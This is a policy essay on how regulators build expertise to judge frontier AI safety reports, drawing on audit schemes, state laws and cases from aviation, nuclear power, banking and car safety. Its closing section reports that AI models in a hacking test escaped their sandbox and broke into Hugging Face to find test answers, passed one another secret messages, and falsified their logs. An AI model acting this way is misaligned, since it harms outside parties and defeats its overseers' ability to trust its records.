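Most of these substitutes work less well for frontier AI. People can judge a surgeon by results, because patients recover or they don't, but an assessor who wrongly clears a dangerous model will probably see no disaster. If careless assessments had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a careless assessor would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Second opinions help more, but when two assessors disagree, someone at the agency has to decide which one to believe.

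Reputation can fail as a safeguard when the company being assessed pays the assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling, and regulators had written those ratings into their rules. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. AI assessors can also depend on developers in other ways. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by California state senator Jerry McNerney.

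An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made private pollution auditors more honest. Factories there hired and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors in that group were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and a second team remeasured some of the chimneys. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less.

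This is good evidence that private auditing can work, but the reform needed someone competent to repeat a sample of the measurements. Measuring a chimney's emissions a second time is also much easier than repeating a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. So an agency can pay outsiders to do most of the interpretation if it has enough expertise of its own to check some of their work and settle disagreements.

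### Private governance under government licence

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) goes further and proposes that private bodies do most of the governing. The government would authorise several of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined and met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

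Ball starts from the same information asymmetry as the advocates of in-house expertise but concludes that a single powerful regulator is a risk, because he thinks officials in a complex technical field find it hard not to defer to the companies. Such a regulator would also give lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professions one convenient place to lobby for rules that protect them from competition with AI.

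His practical objections are perhaps stronger. Overseeing AI will probably require using AI, and government agencies adopt new technology slowly. Congress may also fail to fund an agency whose mission it supports. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips with too little money and outdated computer systems. (Under the Biden-era reporting rule, companies would have sent their quarterly reports to the same bureau.) Finally, companies may share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use it against them. Ball doesn't see hiring as a problem unique to government, because the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts recruited capable people.

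Even when private bodies compete to certify developers, the government still needs to judge the quality of their work. Suppose one body certifies a developer in two weeks and another takes three months. The quick one may be more efficient or may be skipping difficult tests, and developers have little reason to care which. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but an overseer would need to recognise lax work to enforce them. The proposal would greatly reduce the expertise government needs, since judging the methods of a few private bodies takes fewer people than judging every model. Government would still need some expertise, however, and would also have to deal with any developer that stayed out of the scheme.

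### How the new state laws divide the work

California and Illinois adopted laws in 2026 that give private assessors a formal role. California's SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Its AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to make audits compulsory.

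| Law | Who must use an auditor | Who receives the findings | What the state has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Nobody | The law does not say; the state receives a yearly report on the auditor's methods and independence | Whether an auditor's expertise and methods merit recognition |
| AB 1405 (register due by 2029) | Nobody, but anyone who audits compliance with state AI requirements must register | The audited company | Whether an auditor has broken the rules |
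| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers, every year | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General, with a redacted summary for the public | What to do about the findings |

SB 813 resembles Ball's proposal, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. But the final version drops the main incentive in Ball's scheme. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so a developer that pays for one gets no guaranteed protection.

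The law still requires considerable judgment from the state. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use, and the Government Operations Agency has to decide whether these are good enough. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a commission to write the standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final text, the agency must instead consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Rival engineers may correct one another, as Coglianese and his co-authors would hope, but the agency will need its own view on questions where the companies' interests align.

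California also divides the relevant work between two agencies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, while the Government Operations Agency will learn to judge auditors. SB 813 tells the Government Operations Agency to consult other state bodies "as appropriate", which may not bring the two kinds of knowledge together.

AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence. Auditors may not review their own work, negotiate for a job with a company during its audit, or assign staff who held a responsible role at the company in the audited area within the past year. They must describe what they could not examine, which an official would want to know, but that description goes to the company. The state can obtain information when it investigates alleged misconduct. Even this limited role costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) relayed the agency's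 estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, partly from a fund for auditors' fees. At an assumed $250,000 per post, that would pay for 20 to 40 specialists.

Public officials in Illinois will receive full audit reports, which will give the state's emergency agency better information than a company's own account. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes them as audits of compliance with the developer's safety framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test promised in its framework, even if the tests were too easy to detect a dangerous ability, and officials would have to notice that weakness themselves.

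The technology industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Both may be right, and if capable auditors exist but no standard identifies them, the state will need people who can judge which auditors are capable.

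### Public disclosure read by outsiders

A state could make developers publish their safety information and let others study it, instead of hiring or licensing experts. This costs the state very little. Researchers in many specialities can read the same document, and a company can't capture all of them. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case is a good example.

But the reviewers chose that document themselves and spent months on it. An agency can't assume that outsiders will study the report that most needs scrutiny, or finish before a decision is due. Outsiders will never see California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk. They also disagree with one another, as assessors do, even when they are experts.

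Public disclosure works best alongside a small expert staff. An official who understands a published critique can put its best questions to the company and, where the law allows, require answers, which outsiders usually cannot do.

### Decisions the agency has to make itself

Courts limit how much power a government can give to private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, the Court upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission approved them. European courts have applied a similar limit since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, which allows authorities to delegate clearly defined tasks but not broad discretion. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model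 on its behalf, but the Commission itself decides whether to restrict the model.

These rules require an official to make the decision but not to understand it, so a secretary of commerce could sign whatever an assessor recommended. But the proposed FRONTIER Act could require the department to defend a suspension at a hearing, and the department would do badly if none of its staff could explain the evidence.

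Apart from the law, some decisions involve more than technical judgment. If hospitals depend on a model that may also help attackers, suspending it protects some people and harms others. An assessor can estimate the size of each risk but has no mandate to choose between them. Ball agrees that trade-offs between competing interests are political, and argues against a central regulator because he thinks legislatures should resolve them. But a legislature can't meet each time an incident report arrives. Ball is right that these trade-offs are political, though only a small number of decisions involve them.

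### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

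Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, when it could move the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in a 2020 review that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not.

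The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. This and the FAA's limited involvement left it unable to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying the software were adequate. Boeing's documents were long and fragmented, and didn't evaluate MCAS as a complete system. The panel did not say that Boeing had fragmented them on purpose, but the effect was close to what Wagner describes. A second inspector general's report, in 2021, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

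FAA engineers could have found some of the problems without repeating Boeing's analysis. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but had not reproduced the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The tests therefore measured how pilots handled a single fault. An engineer could have discovered this in an afternoon by asking exactly what the simulator had shown the pilots.

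Lack of expertise was not the only cause of the crashes. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA also made a serious mistake even when it had good information. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The Joint Authorities panel said that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently engaged.

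Congress took a similar view in 2020. It allowed delegation to continue, but required the FAA to first review and validate the manufacturer's assumptions about how people would respond when critical systems were involved. FAA staff must understand the safety analysis well enough to find the assumptions it depends on, though they don't have to redo the whole analysis.

### Which tasks belong in government

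Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They found that public bodies do more of this work when four things are high: the potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies also do more when a few companies dominate the market. In US aviation, public bodies take part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government only oversees the auditors.

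For frontier AI, this pattern suggests that government should take part directly in tests for national security dangers, especially tests that require sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, could check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks.

The comparison describes how industries divide the work but doesn't measure which arrangement works best. Aviation ranks near the top for government involvement, and 70% to 90% of the regulator's audit staff are technical specialists, yet the FAA misunderstood MCAS. Formal involvement in every step therefore doesn't guarantee that an agency knows enough about the part that fails.

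The paper also estimates that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing. It counted about 1,800 people in aviation, 1,200 in medical devices and 40 in nuclear cybersecurity, then scaled each figure to the $25 billion revenue of the US generative AI industry in 2024. The three results range from 100 to 2,000. The paper calls the estimate a rough first attempt. Because the method is based on revenue, the estimate would double if the industry's revenue doubled, even if the same companies were training the same number of models.

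### How much expertise the argument supports

It may be more useful to estimate staffing from the workload. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each model comes with a separate safety case for each of four dangers. That makes 80 safety cases a year. If reviewing each one took four person-months, as it did for Google DeepMind's, the agency would need about 27 full-time staff. Repeating the tests would take more people. Stein and colleagues think that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If a team of twelve spent a month on each safety case, roughly the minimum time that Europe's Code of Practice recommends for evaluators, the agency would need another 80 full-time staff, as well as secure facilities and a lot of computing power.

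A large government can afford that, so cost alone isn't a sufficient reason against it. A better reason not to repeat every test is that a repeated test has the same flaws as the original. If the FAA had rerun Boeing's simulator sessions exactly, it would have left out the same alarms. Agencies should therefore first hire people who can question a method and choose between conflicting interpretations. This is a reason for every agency that has to act on safety reports to have such people, even if private assessors do most of the testing.

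It supports having a smaller team that can redo the analysis. The Gujarat experiment suggests that repeating a random sample of auditors' work can help keep them honest, and some tests need access that a government may not want to give private firms. Stein and colleagues add that public bodies learn to judge evaluations partly by running them. Repeating a random tenth of the tests in the example would take about eight people. They would not have to work for the agency that receives the reports, and one team at a national institute could serve several agencies.

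## How routine reporting builds an agency's expertise

An agency that hires a small team to question safety reports can recruit people who know machine learning, statistics or network security, but it can't easily find people who know what an ordinary quarter looks like at five rival developers, because very few people outside those companies have ever seen one. The team would have to learn this from the reports themselves. Several proposals for AI reporting rely on that happening, but in older reporting systems for nuclear power, banking and car safety, it has happened only some of the time.

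### The claim in AI policy

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed an early version of the idea for AI in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to detect changes. They wanted governments to test AI products already on sale for bias and robustness, follow progress on research benchmarks, and track who was using large amounts of computing power. They cited a 2019 NIST study as an example to follow. It tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found significant differences in how well they worked across demographic groups.

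Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should keep the core of this work in-house, even if outsiders did parts of it. Doing the work would build a public-sector staff who could analyse advancing technology and advise other departments about it. They suggested that this indirect benefit might exceed the value of the information itself, but they did not test the idea. They also warned that the plan could fail if the measurement body had no real connection to the officials making decisions. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a need policymakers already had.

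Under the proposal, officials would have examined what any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to company information. Under SB 53 and the European Code, developers now send officials information that customers never see, such as assessments of internal use. This information is better, but officials get less practice in choosing what to measure and running the test.

Later proposals relied more on reports from companies. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that developers voluntarily tell the British government about a new model's test results and computing use before, during and after training. They expected this to "build frontier AI expertise" in the office receiving the reports, and proposed staffing it with a policy manager and two subject-matter experts. After a series of workshops on frontier AI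 regulation, Toner and Fist argued that an office running a US register of frontier models could act as a "seed crystal" for greater regulatory capacity. They recommended starting with reporting partly because agencies lacked the capacity to enforce anything more demanding.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which preceded SB 53, similarly recommended reporting of harmful events so that the state could learn which ones its existing powers covered and where it needed new powers. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, but it warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. An agency could therefore collect benchmark results carefully for years and still not learn about those capabilities.

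### How officials learn from repeated reports

A history of reports gives officials a baseline. Suppose an agency has received an average of 4 incident reports a quarter for many years, and this quarter it receives 10. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of *k* reports is e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / *k*!. Adding up the probabilities for 0 to 9 reports and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of 10 or more:

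1 − Σ (from *k* = 0 to 9) e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / *k*! ≈ 0.008.

Chance alone would produce a quarter like this, with 10 reports, about 0.8% of the time, so the agency should find out what happened. An agency in its first quarter of operation might not know whether 10 reports was many or few.

The baseline improves gradually. If 10 reports arrive in the latest quarter and 4 arrived in the only earlier one, the increase is weak evidence that the rate has changed. At a constant rate, each of the 14 reports was equally likely to fall in either quarter, and the chance that 10 or more would fall in the latest one is about 9%. With two years of history, again averaging 4 reports a quarter, that chance is about 1.5%.

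The calculation assumes that "incident" keeps the same meaning, that people use the product about as much as before, and that companies are still as willing to report. If use doubled and nothing else changed, the agency should expect 8 reports, and 10 or more would arrive by chance 28% of the time. A company that improved its monitoring could also report more incidents while its product became safer. All of these assumptions are doubtful for frontier models, because developers replace the models and find new uses for them every few months.

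Officials also have to account for how many categories of incident they track. If they track 20, each averaging 4 incidents a quarter, there is about a 15% chance that at least one category will reach 10 in any given quarter, and almost an even chance that this will happen at least once in a year. An analyst who knows this will respond to a single high count with a phone call and will want more evidence before opening a formal investigation.

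A company's report is easier to judge when compared with its competitors' reports. Suppose four developers report that their AI agents take unauthorised actions in about 1 task in 10,000, and a fifth reports none in a million tasks. The fifth report would be reassuring if read alone, but at the others' rate, that developer's agents would have taken about 100 unauthorised actions. The developer may have a much better model, or it may not be looking for such actions.

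Comparisons like this depend on shared categories, and officials often find out which categories work only by trying to sort reports into them. "Unauthorised access" might cover both an agent that opened a file it didn't need and an agent that broke into another company's server. After fifty reports, an analyst would probably want to split the category in two. The new counts couldn't then be compared with the old baseline unless the agency had kept the original reports and someone had time to sort them again.

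Staff can get better at interpreting reports with practice. Someone who has read a hundred accounts of root causes is likely to notice one that stops at "human error" without explaining why the error was easy to make. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition through practice only when their environment has stable patterns and they find out whether their judgments were right. Analysts of catastrophic risks rarely get that feedback, so near misses are valuable for practice as well as for warning.

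Experienced staff also ask better follow-up questions. In the first year, an official might ask a company for more detail. A year later, the same official might ask what share of tasks the monitor covered and who checked the ones it flagged. The agency can then add the most useful questions to its standard form, so every company answers them.

Finally, officials can check their own predictions. Suppose an analyst gives each of 20 incidents a 50% chance of recurring within a year, and only 4 recur. If the analyst's probabilities were right, the chance of 4 or fewer recurring would be about 0.6%, so the analyst is almost certainly too pessimistic. The agency can discover this only if the analyst wrote the predictions down and companies report what happened afterwards. Europe's mandatory final reports should help more than California's optional amendments.

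### What an agency must already know

This assumes that somebody at the agency can understand the first reports. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that an organisation's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and use it depends largely on what it already knows. They were writing about companies, whose own research produces inventions and also keeps them able to understand other people's. This is one reason for a company to do research that its rivals could copy.

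Cohen and Levinthal drew two further conclusions that apply well to an agency. First, absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what individual employees know, because someone has to carry information from the person who receives it to the person who can use it. Second, absorptive capacity builds on itself, so a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to notice that it should start again, because it no longer has anyone who would recognise the signs.

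If this holds for agencies, reporting can add to an agency's expertise only if it already has some. An office where nobody understands AI agents would learn little from reports on them, however many it received. The theory also suggests hiring experts before the reports begin to arrive. But its original evidence came from manufacturers' research spending, and regulators face different incentives, so the theory should be compared with what happened at actual agencies.

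### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, raising the pressure until a relief valve opened to let some coolant out. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

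An instrument showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into it. The operators wrongly concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they worked out that the relief valve was open, and they closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and its core suffered no damage.

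The same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, with the reactor near full power. The operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. They left the backup valve open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

Several people had foreseen this. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors, and relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times before the accident, but it had not told its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the company urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but his warning got lost between departments. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (a public power company), sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis of how the rising water level might mislead operators. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its other customers about his concern. At Three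 Mile Island, the analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and their summaries could take months to reach the training department.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also had the information, but it had no settled way of learning from it. It required plants to report unusual events, it knew about Davis-Besse, and in January 1978 one of its officials pointed out that operators might make this mistake, but it did not warn the plants. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined how the NRC collected and evaluated these reports in *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (1979), which appeared two months before the accident. GAO told the NRC's chairman that the agency needed to define why it was assessing the reports, how it should assess them and who was responsible.

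The NRC's outside advisers were looking into the same problem. A subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards met on 22–24 March 1979 to review how the NRC handled event reports and what it could learn from them (ACRS, 1979). The accident happened four days after the meeting ended. The full committee's review of the reports from 1976 to 1978 is dated September 1979, according to a letter from the NRC (1980).

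Later in 1979 the NRC created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, mainly to study event reports, and made Michelson its first director. The NRC then improved the reports through a rule that took effect in 1984. The rule requires a plant to describe each event clearly enough that a reader who knows nuclear plants in general, but not that particular one, can follow what happened. The plant must also explain the cause, assess the consequences for safety and mention any similar events it has had before.

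The NRC also started the accident sequence precursor programme, in which analysts take events that did no serious harm and calculate the probability that each would have led to core damage. Suppose a fault disables one of two emergency cooling systems. If the other system had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the operators then had a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore cooling, the probability of core damage given the fault was 1 in 1,000. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

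In the first results, published in 1982, analysts identified 169 precursors among about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They estimated that the likely rate of severe core damage in that period was between 1.7 and 4.5 times per 1,000 years of reactor operation. A government study in 1975 had predicted about 0.05 times per 1,000 years. Industry reviewers argued that the new estimate was much too high, and it probably was for plants that had since fixed their faults. Still, the NRC could for the first time compare a theoretical prediction with what had happened at the plants.

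The results of all this are harder to judge. The average US reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. But the industry also set up its own safety institute after the accident, retrained its operators and redesigned control rooms, so event reporting wasn't the only likely cause of the improvement. The evidence that the NRC gained expertise is more direct. Its analysts began using event reports to estimate how often many kinds of equipment failure occurred. The models they used for precursors grew into a set of NRC risk models covering every US plant, so the agency no longer had to rely on each company's own calculation of risk.

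The expertise was easy to lose, though. In 1999 the NRC abolished the office and spread its work among other offices. Three years later, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. An NRC task force concluded that the agency had not adequately reviewed and followed up relevant experience from other plants. The reorganisation may not have been decisive, because the plant's owner had also misled the NRC. But the agency missed the lesson while still receiving reports, which suggests that the reorganisation may have contributed.

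### Bank stress tests

When the Federal Reserve began stress testing banks, it had plenty of economists but too little data. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital afterwards. In the first big US test, in 2009, the 19 largest banks estimated their own losses, and supervisors compared the figures with benchmarks and adjusted them. The supervisors could question a bank's estimate but could not easily replace it with their own.

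After Congress made such tests a legal requirement in 2010, the Fed began to collect much more detail on standard forms. Banks now send monthly records on individual mortgages and credit card accounts, and quarterly records on corporate loans of $1 million or more. The Fed's economists use these data to build their own loss models. For many types of loan, the expected loss is

probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed.

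If a $10 million loan has a 3% chance of defaulting in a recession, and the bank would lose 40% of the money if it did, the expected loss is $120,000. The Fed uses many banks' records to estimate how the chance of default and the share lost change as unemployment rises or house prices fall. It generally applies the same model to every bank, so two banks with identical loans should get the same result, however optimistic either bank is.

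Research on banks' own estimates suggests that this independence is valuable. Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the risks that US banks reported for loans they had made jointly, and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk (*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, 2018). A supervisor who saw only one bank's figures could not have noticed this. In Europe, where banks run their own models in the official tests, Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs found that some banks changed their models between 2014 and 2016 in ways that reduced their projected losses.

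Banks have criticised the Fed's models for years, mainly because the models help determine how much capital each bank must hold and the Fed has kept important details secret. They say they can't plan for requirements that change from year to year without a clear explanation, or challenge errors they can't see. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the full models and take comments on them. The Fed had kept the details secret to stop banks from choosing risky assets that appeared safe under the models.

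The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac showed the danger of publishing a model and then leaving it alone. Before the 2008 crisis, it did not re-estimate its public stress-test model as mortgage lending changed, and it had stopped checking the model's predictions against the data it had. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen concluded in 2015 that the model badly underestimated the losses that followed.

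A single supervisory model can also be wrong about every bank at once, and its builders become expert mainly in the risks that the scenarios cover. Silicon Valley Bank was not yet subject to the Fed's stress test when it failed in March 2023. The test might not have helped much, because the previous year's scenario assumed falling interest rates, while rising rates had caused the bank's losses. The models also haven't had a clear test in a recession, since government support kept loan losses low in 2020. The Fed's reporting system clearly let it form its own judgment of the banks, but it's less clear how accurate that judgment is.

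### Car defects and the General Motors ignition switch

The US car-safety regulator also received detailed reports for years but learned much less from them. In 2000 Congress authorised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require "early warning" data from manufacturers. Every quarter, manufacturers send counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage, along with every claim of death or injury and reports from their technical staff on problems in the field. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation checks this data for signs of a defect that may need a recall.

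From 2003, some of these reports described an ignition switch in General Motors cars that could slip out of position while the car was moving, for example when the driver's knee knocked the key ring. That shut off the engine, disabled the power steering and power brakes, and stopped the airbags from deploying in a crash. GM did not recall the cars until 2014. The defect caused at least 124 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations*.

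Before the recall, the office received about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 reports of death or injury from GM on the affected models, and 9,266 complaints from consumers. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, gives these figures and explains in detail why the office learned so little from the reports and complaints.

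The categories were too vague to reveal a pattern. Manufacturers sorted problems under 24 broad codes, although a car can have more than 15,000 components. A fault in an airbag part in a seat could be filed under airbags, seats or the electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, the office declined to advise them. GM filed one report of the ignition fault under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another under "Electrical" and a bulletin about it under "Steering". Some companies avoided the word "fire" and wrote "strange odor".

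The office did little to check what it received. It could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so, and its director told the auditors that the office relied on an "honor system". One manufacturer did not report about 1,700 claims of death or injury. The office asked the company about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012 but took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014. The office's requests for the documents behind the numbers fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to 4 a year in 2010–2014, because the staff had too much other work.

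The office also lacked a proper baseline. It ran four statistical tests on manufacturers' counts, an approach the auditors' experts considered sound in principle. But it had not consistently worked out what the results would look like if there were no defects, so its staff couldn't tell a real signal from random variation. Some of the people who interpreted the tests had no training in statistics, and one test gave different answers when rerun on the same data.

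An analyst who doesn't understand the product can misread even a baseline. In 2007 an airbag investigator argued against opening a case because the affected cars drew airbag complaints at about the same rate as similar models. But airbags fail to deploy for many reasons, often legitimate ones, so a normal number of complaints could easily include some with a new and fatal cause.

In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash wrote that the ignition switch had probably moved out of position and prevented the airbags from deploying. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about the same fault. GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA, where two staff members reviewed it, but neither noted the link between the switch and the airbags. One of them blamed the long delay between the first and last impacts for the airbags not deploying. Officials later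 said they had been unsure when these airbags were supposed to deploy.

This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument. The trooper knew what to look for, despite having fewer reports than the regulator. The office had thousands of reports, but three of its screeners who handled airbag cases had no training in airbags.

The office also gave itself few chances to learn from its mistakes. In November 2007 a panel declined to investigate the airbag failures and didn't record why. It asked for further monitoring, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2013 the office turned down 32 of 56 proposed investigations into cars and other light vehicles, 18 of them without a documented reason. About 70% of the investigations it opened in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, but officials preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, and the figure excludes the ones they rejected.

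GM bears much of the blame. In a 2015 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted concealing the defect from the regulator. The inspector general did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything. Even so, the regulator had enough information to ask the right question.

Staffing was part of the problem. Thirteen people handled the data and complaints before an investigation began. One of them did the first screening of about 330 consumer complaints a day in roughly half his working hours, which left less than a minute for each. After the audit, NHTSA agreed to make all 17 changes the inspector general recommended. Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, reported that the Obama administration wanted to raise the office's budget to $31.3 million, about triple the budget at the time.

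### Reports, analysts or both

The NRC after 1979 and the Federal Reserve had staff whose main job was to analyse what companies sent, and who knew enough about reactors or loans to do it. Both agencies received detailed information in a consistent form and used it to build their own models, which they could compare with a company's claims or with later events. The NHTSA office lacked most of this. It had the legal power to follow up but seldom used it, and outside warnings didn't reach anyone who would act on them. The NRC was in a similar position before the accident, which suggests the difference isn't due to the technology or to how much a country fears it.

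The volume of reporting doesn't explain the difference either, since two agencies with many reports still lacked expertise. NHTSA had far more reports than its staff could read, and the NRC had thousands on file at the time of the Three Mile Island meltdown.

Funded analysts seem to matter more than the reports, but the Fed's experience suggests that they aren't enough. The Fed already employed many economists in 2009 and still depended on banks' own loss estimates, because nobody could model individual loans without records of them. Analysts and reports each appear to be of little use without the other.

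These cases can't show how much of the improvement came from either one. The NRC hired analysts, rewrote its reporting rules and came under intense political pressure within a few years, and the Fed built its data collection and its modelling teams together. A better test would compare similar agencies that received the same reports but had different numbers of analysts, but no such comparison seems to exist. The cases are also well known because something went badly wrong, so they may not be typical of reporting systems.

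The two-expert staff that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed may be closer to adequate for AI than it looks. Two experts could not have handled the 78,000 complaints NHTSA received in 2014, but a handful of frontier developers will send far fewer documents, and the experts could read many of them closely. The greater danger is that the two experts leave. An agency could reduce that risk by having them record why they dismissed a report as well as why they pursued one. It could also count the follow-up questions it sends each year, which takes little effort. A fall like NHTSA's from 23 to 4 would be an early sign that the agency's staff had stopped learning from the reports.

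## Which reporting rules an agency can learn from

Analysts can learn only from what companies send them. The reporting rules determine which events a company must report, when it must report them, how much it must write and whether officials may ask for more. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and California officials later said that the state's rules did not require a report.

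### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's first account, relayed in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

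At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. The incident involved no death, injury or catastrophe, so only the law's clause on models that deceive their developers could have applied. That clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception. KQED took the exemption to cover OpenAI's test, but that is debatable because the test was meant to measure hacking.

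OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. In late August, the groups reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. Snow had given the state's view before that report. Whether an incident meets a threshold can depend on facts that only an investigation uncovers.

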